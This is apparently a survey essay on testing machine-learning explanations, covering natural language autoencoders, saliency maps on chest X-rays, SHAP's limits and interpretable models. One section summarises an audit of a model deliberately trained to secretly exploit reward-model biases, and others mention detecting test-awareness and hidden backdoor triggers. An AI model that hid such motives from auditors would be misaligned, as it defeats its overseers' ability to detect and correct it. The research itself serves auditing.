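The audit covered only two of the smaller released NLAs, and a classifier that counts words can miss meaning that a careful reader would catch. The explanations did much better on another dataset, in which users stated opinions, with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.92. But that dataset had only 32 distinct claims, and the pressure worked in almost half of the trials, which probably made the task easier.

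Sood used a word-counting classifier because a language-model judge had failed a control. The judge had to pick which of two explanations came from the swayed case. It did well when an added sentence named the influence. When Sood added an unusual word to every swayed explanation and no others, the judge was right 43% of the time for one NLA and 70.5% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be a harsh test, since a judge without labelled examples could detect the word but have no way to tell which group it marked. But many of the results in this and earlier sections depend on such judges, and testing one on a known signal takes little effort.

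Even a large improvement in prediction can't show whether a network relies on the drain or the lung edge unless the test includes films where the two point to different answers.

### Which checks expose which failures

An explainer can have any of the failures below and still do well on the checks in the last column.

| Failure | Check that exposes it | Checks that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The answers come from the text and owe nothing to the activations | Text-only baseline | Accuracy on questions about the text |
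| The answers come from the explainer's own knowledge | A target model that hasn't learned the facts | Planted facts, if the explainer is a copy of the target |
| The explainer makes up reasoning from the problem and the answer | Problems the target gets wrong | Problems the target gets right |
| The explainer suspects a test but the target doesn't | Text-only baseline on the same transcripts | Comparing tests with real use; more realistic prompts |
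| The choice of features encodes the label | EVAL-X, in most cases | Accuracy of a predictor trained with the selector |
| The wording carries a private code | Paraphrasing or translating the explanation | FVE |
| False content stands for true content, such as "lung edge" for a drain | Checking claims against the input; a reconstructor trained separately | FVE; paraphrasing |
| The details are false | Checking claims against the input | FVE, as the warm start with false summaries showed |
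| The answers are too vague to be wrong | AObench's test for specific answers | Counting false claims |
| The explanation names an influence but not whether it changed the output | Running the target with and without the influence | Asking whether the explanation names the influence and the answer |
| The explanation credits a feature that always accompanies the real one | Inputs on which the two features disagree | Expert ratings; prediction tests on ordinary inputs |
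| The judge overlooks evidence in the explanation | Planting a known signal for the judge to find | Agreement between repeated runs of the same judge |

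## Choosing between learned, expert-written and post-hoc explanations

Knowing what the reader wants explained rules out most of the options before cost needs to be considered. A radiologist who wants to know whether a patient has a collapsed lung needs a colleague's note about the lung edge, but an engineer who suspects that the network relied on the chest drain needs evidence about the network.

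| What the reader wants to know | What to try first | How to check it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an expert would say about a case | Ask the expert; for thousands of cases, train a model on experts' reasons | Look for the cited evidence in the input; compare with new expert reasons | Expert time |
| Which features predict the label in the data | A selector whose predictor learned from random masks | EVAL-X; data from another site | Labels and training |
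| Whether one feature changed one prediction | Change the feature and run the model again | Repeat with different replacement values | A few model runs and a realistic edit |
| How a score divides among the features | SHAP for a few inputs, a trained explainer for many | Slow, accurate SHAP values on a sample | Often thousands of model runs per input, or one training run |
| Whether an activation contains a particular fact | A linear probe | Held-out labelled examples | Labelled examples |
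| What a language model might represent, when nobody knows what to ask | A natural language autoencoder (NLA) | Independent evidence for each lead | Training two language models, then hundreds of tokens per activation |
| Exactly how a model reaches its decisions | A model simple enough to read | Read it | Possibly some accuracy |

Expert-written and learned explanations also need to be redone at different times. A radiologist's reasons for a diagnosis stay valid when the hospital replaces its diagnostic model, but an explainer trained on the old model's outputs or activations may be wrong about the new one and need retraining.

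### Expert labels and machine-made labels

A concept bottleneck model predicts the label from named concepts, so someone has to label those concepts in the training data. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can label them much more cheaply than people can. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole and colleagues compared such labels with existing annotations on three image datasets. The table shows the best labelling model for each dataset. Precision falls when a model reports concepts that aren't there, and recall falls when it misses ones that are.

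| Images | Concepts | Best labelling model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 112 | Grounding DINO | 97% | 90% |
| Celebrity faces | 39 | LLaVA | 69% | 67% |
| Computer-drawn shapes | 42 | CLIP | 32% | 30% |

The drawn shapes should have been the easiest, since their concepts are simple ones such as colour and shape. Debole and colleagues suspect that the labelling models did badly on them because synthetic images look unlike the models' training data. Chest X-rays also look unlike most pictures on the web, so good results on birds are weak evidence that these models would work in a hospital.

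They then trained bottleneck models on the different labels. In the next table, the first number is the F1 score for the final label, where 1 is perfect, and the second is the average AUC for the concepts.

| Source of the concept labels | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing annotations | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| CLIP | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
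| Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

The faces are the worrying case. The model trained on CLIP's labels was better at its task, which was to predict the celebrity's recorded gender, than the model trained on human annotations, although its concepts were much worse. Someone who checked only the final predictions would have preferred it. (Guessing should give an AUC of about 0.5, so averages of 0.25 are odd, and I would trust the ranking of the methods more than the absolute values.)

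Human labels did not prevent leakage either. On a scale where 1 is the worst, the face model trained on human annotations scored 0.41 for leakage, compared with 0.53 for CLIP and 0.92 for Grounding DINO. On the birds, human annotations led to more leakage than the other two, with a score of 0.10 compared with at most 0.02.

Debole and colleagues used fairly small labelling models because of the cost of larger ones. Current models would probably label better. A cheap precaution is to have an expert label a few hundred images, compare those labels with the model's for each concept, and pay for more expert labels only where the model does badly. Debole and colleagues suggest something similar, and a later paper of theirs, listed in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), is about refining machine-made concepts with minimal annotations.

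### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known comparison of post-hoc methods with experts. It compares seven saliency methods with two radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same kinds of finding to show how well people agree.

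Grad-CAM generally did best, but its peak fell inside the outline 29% less often than the point chosen by the second group of radiologists. The gap was largest for lung lesions, and was generally larger for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Grad-CAM overlapped the outlines better than the radiologists did for two findings, atelectasis and consolidation.

A heatmap that misses the outline isn't necessarily unfaithful, as Saporta and colleagues explain. The method may misrepresent a network that uses the right part of the image, or it may correctly represent a network that uses the wrong part. The method and the network can also both be wrong. An engineer who rejected a map because it peaked on the drain might therefore discard evidence that the network relies on the drain.

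Their results for support devices, a category that includes tubes and wires, show how hard it is to tell these cases apart. The network identified films with devices almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but the peak of the map fell on the device in only 36% of cases. The map may be too coarse. Grad-CAM produced a 14-by-14 grid, which the researchers stretched over films about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell is about 140 pixels wide, much wider than a thin tube. Or the network may identify these films by something else, such as signs that the patient was lying in bed. Comparing the map with an outline of the device can't show which explanation is right, but editing the device out of the film and running the network again would help.

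Agreement with radiologists is also weak evidence that an explanation shows what the model used. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, the convolutional network's map peaked inside the radiologist's box in 96% of cases of enlarged heart at the hospital that supplied the training data. But the heart is large and always in roughly the same place, so a map that ignored the network and always peaked there would probably do well too. Similarly, the radiologists who preferred REAL-X's selections were judging how useful the selections were for diagnosis, not whether they showed what the model used.

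### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that needs no expert. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the output layer, and compared the maps before and after. A map that depends on what the network learned should change a lot. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but maps from some other methods, such as guided backpropagation, barely changed. Guided backpropagation kept highlighting the edges of objects, much as a simple edge detector would.

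Failing this test is a serious problem for a map, but passing it shows only that the map depends on the network's weights. Chapagai and colleagues ran the test on both their chest X-ray networks by randomising the final layer. The new Grad-CAM maps had almost no correlation with the old ones for the convolutional network (0.03) and a slightly negative correlation for the vision transformer (−0.13), so the maps passed for both networks.

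They then tested whether the maps could be used to warn a doctor that a particular prediction was wrong. They scored each map's concentration on the chest by dividing the chest's share of the attribution by its share of the film, so a chest that takes up 60% of the film and receives 90% of the attribution scores 1.5. At two hospitals in Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest network confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting by the maps gave a slightly worse result than keeping all the findings. Adding the maps to a confidence-based error detector gave no meaningful improvement anywhere, and it made the detector worse for the convolutional network at the Hanoi hospitals.

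A network that relies on chest drains would score well on this measure, because the drains are inside the chest. Still, a sensible-looking heatmap is not a reason to believe the diagnosis.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports much better results. Its Grad-CAM maps overlapped well with radiologists' outlines of tumours, and three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they could see the maps. But each radiologist read every scan first without the map and then with it, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the scan twice.

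### What a SHAP value cannot tell an applicant

A positive SHAP value for income doesn't reliably show that a higher income would raise the score, although people often read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than guessing, and the problem shows up even in very simple models.

Suppose four lending models use only income, and SHAP compares each applicant with a baseline population in which half the people earn $20,000 and half earn $80,000. These are the models' scores, with invented numbers:

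| | $20,000 | $45,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 | $80,000 | SHAP value at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Model C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Model D | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Models A, B and C all score an applicant earning $50,000 at 0.5. The baseline average is 0.3, so the applicant gets a SHAP value of 0.2 from each model. But a $5,000 raise would help the applicant under A, hurt under B and do nothing under C. Model D treats the raise exactly as A does but gives a negative SHAP value, because it scores borrowers earning $20,000 and $80,000 differently from A.

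The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- It is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- It is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness determines the feature's attribution in a model with one feature, and linearity extends this to any model that adds up separate functions, one for each feature.

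There are also two conditions on the setting. The feature must vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline must include values outside the range we are asking about, like the borrowers on $20,000 and $80,000. The possible models must also be flexible enough to do one thing near the applicant and something else further away, as ordinary neural networks are. (A drain that is either present or absent doesn't meet the first condition, although Bilodeau and colleagues say a similar proof works for features with more than a few values.)

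Now let someone look at the attribution and guess which of two behaviours the model has near the applicant, such as rising or falling. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

where specificity is the chance of a right guess when the model has the first behaviour, sensitivity is the chance when it has the second, and both are for the least favourable model. A coin flip already reaches 1.

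This is a worst case, so the methods might do better on real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and whether the feature mattered. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

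The theorem doesn't apply to gradients because they aren't complete. The gradient is positive for model A, negative for B and zero for C, which answers the applicant's question for a small enough change in income. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs and recording its outputs.

The SHAP value of 0.2 still correctly describes how the applicant compares with the baseline, but it doesn't show what the applicant should change. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), however, argues that attributing a score to single features fails even for very simple functions if the features are correlated. It proposes crediting groups of features instead.

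### Which learned explainers escape the theorem

An explainer trained to reproduce SHAP values has the same problem. FastSHAP can correct its values to add up to the required total, so for a model with one feature it would return the same 0.2 for A, B and C. Its default values break the linearity condition when features are correlated, but only because they can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, which doesn't make the explanation more useful.

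The theorem doesn't cover explainers trained to reproduce LIME or selectors such as REAL-X, because their outputs don't have to add up to a set total. These methods still aren't necessarily informative, since a selector that returns "income" for models A, B and C gives the applicant less information than the SHAP value did.

Text explainers fall outside it too. They can answer the right question, for example by outputting "a higher income would raise the score", but putting the answer in a sentence doesn't make it correct. An explainer trained on loan officers' reasons would probably output the same sentence for model B.

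The best candidates are explainers trained on measured changes, like the one Li, Guo and colleagues trained to predict how a model would answer once a hint was removed. If we raised each applicant's income by $5,000 and recorded the change in score, the training targets for an applicant earning $50,000 would be 0.1 for model A, −0.1 for B and 0 for C. Such an explainer learns to predict what Bilodeau and colleagues would find by running the model, and anyone who doubts a prediction can check it by running the model themselves.

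### Finding a planted motive

In the comparisons so far, each explanation was judged on its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tools on a complete task, auditing the model from the previous section that secretly exploits reward-model biases.

Without access to the training data, the agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and, according to Anthropic, less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. The main designed alternative, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), revealed features for particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea of a reward-model bias that connects them. In an earlier study, SAEs had helped only when their own training data included the documents that planted the motive, so they may have worked mainly as a way to search those documents.

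Access to the training data changed the ranking, making text search the best tool as long as the agent looked in the right place. Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the fictional study, often found it almost at once by searching for something like "reward model". The NLA added nothing for them and was almost a distraction. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the fault came from a later stage of training and mostly looked there. The NLA helped again for these agents.

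A success rate of 12% to 15% is low for a single audit, but an auditor can run many. If each run independently had a 13% chance of success, ten runs would have about a 75% chance of at least one, compared with at most 26% at the baseline's rate. The auditor would still have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

One reason to be cautious about the comparison is that it used only one target model. Another is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended an earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the rubric had undervalued it. The change seems fair, but it probably helps NLAs most. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. They mostly helped to connect the behaviours to a common cause.

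NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. They write about 500 tokens per activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, whereas SAEs and linear probes might need little enough compute to monitor a model throughout its training.

### Training the tools end to end

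Some researchers want to understand networks completely, from the bottom up. Others prefer to work on specific safety problems where they can measure progress. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Steinhardt argues for a third approach, which is to train an AI assistant to do the interpreting:

1. Choose a task that an assistant could do well only by learning something important about the target model's internals, such as predicting the effect of an intervention or finding which neurons to switch off to turn on a given behaviour.
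2. Train the assistant on a very large number of examples.
3. Make what it has learned available to people, for example by forcing it through a short list of readable concepts, as in Predictive Concept Decoders.

The assistant's main attraction is that it should improve with more data and computing power, while methods that depend on people's ideas about how networks work may not. Steinhardt expects such assistants to become better than people at understanding a particular model. In this approach, SAE features are useful because people can inspect a short list of them, and Steinhardt would also accept logical formulas or anything else that people can read.

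An obvious objection to learned explainers is that they explain one opaque network with another, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise it against their own method. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led the verbalizer to write a given sentence, and the verbalizer might make inferences that the target model never made. A linear probe is much less able to do this. They also worry that a model might contain information that it can't express in words, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor.

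I don't think opacity alone is a good reason to reject a learned explainer. We can test whether it correctly predicts the effects of interventions without knowing how it does so, just as we can check a thermometer in boiling water without knowing how it works. We can't do this for questions where we have nothing to check the answer against, such as whether the target model suspects it is being tested. A good record on measurable questions is some evidence that the explainer's answers to these questions are right, but the method it uses on the measurable ones may not work here.

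The first step is also harder than it sounds. Li, Guo and colleagues' explainer predicted the results of activation patching almost as well without the activation as with it, even though the task seems to require knowledge of the target's internals.

Steinhardt also proposes rewarding an assistant for how well people perform with its help, using a language model in place of the people. This is safer than rewarding explanations that people like, because it tests what people can do with the explanations. It still depends on choosing tasks where a convenient but false explanation would lead people to the wrong answer.

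### Using a model that needs no explainer

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Rudin, 2019) rejects separate explanations of black-box models for decisions such as bail and parole. Such an explanation must be wrong about the model in some cases, because one that was always right would be an equivalent model and could replace the original. Rudin also disputes that simple models are less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age and number of previous offences, many models usually do about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. One of her examples is a model that predicts rearrest from three short rules about age, sex and previous offences, and is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system used in American courts.

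For tables of meaningful data, I think a good default is to try a short list of rules or a small scoring system first. Either takes little time to fit, and comparing it with the complicated model shows how much accuracy the complexity adds. If it adds none, there is no reason to train an explainer.

The argument is weaker for images and text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. Concept bottleneck models are meant to make image classifiers readable, but they lost some accuracy in Koh and colleagues' tests on bird photographs. They can also look more readable than they are. Debole and colleagues tested face classifiers with a bottleneck of named concepts and a simple final layer, and found that many of the concepts did not match their names. For chest X-rays, *MedicalPatchNet* instead uses a classifier that works on patches of the image and produces its own heatmap.

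Even an exact account of the model may not answer the reader's question. In the convolutional network that Chapagai and colleagues tested, the values in the full heatmap average to the network's score, apart from a constant. The map is therefore an exact breakdown of the final step, but they still couldn't use it to tell which diagnoses were wrong. A readable model can also mislead people about the data. The earlier linear model with a negative weight on the lung edge is fully transparent, but a doctor who took it as medical knowledge would learn something false about the disease.

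Rudin's advice is for people who can still choose which model to build. An auditor examining a finished language model can't replace it with three rules, and neither can a hospital that bought its classifier. They have to explain the model they have or refuse to use it.
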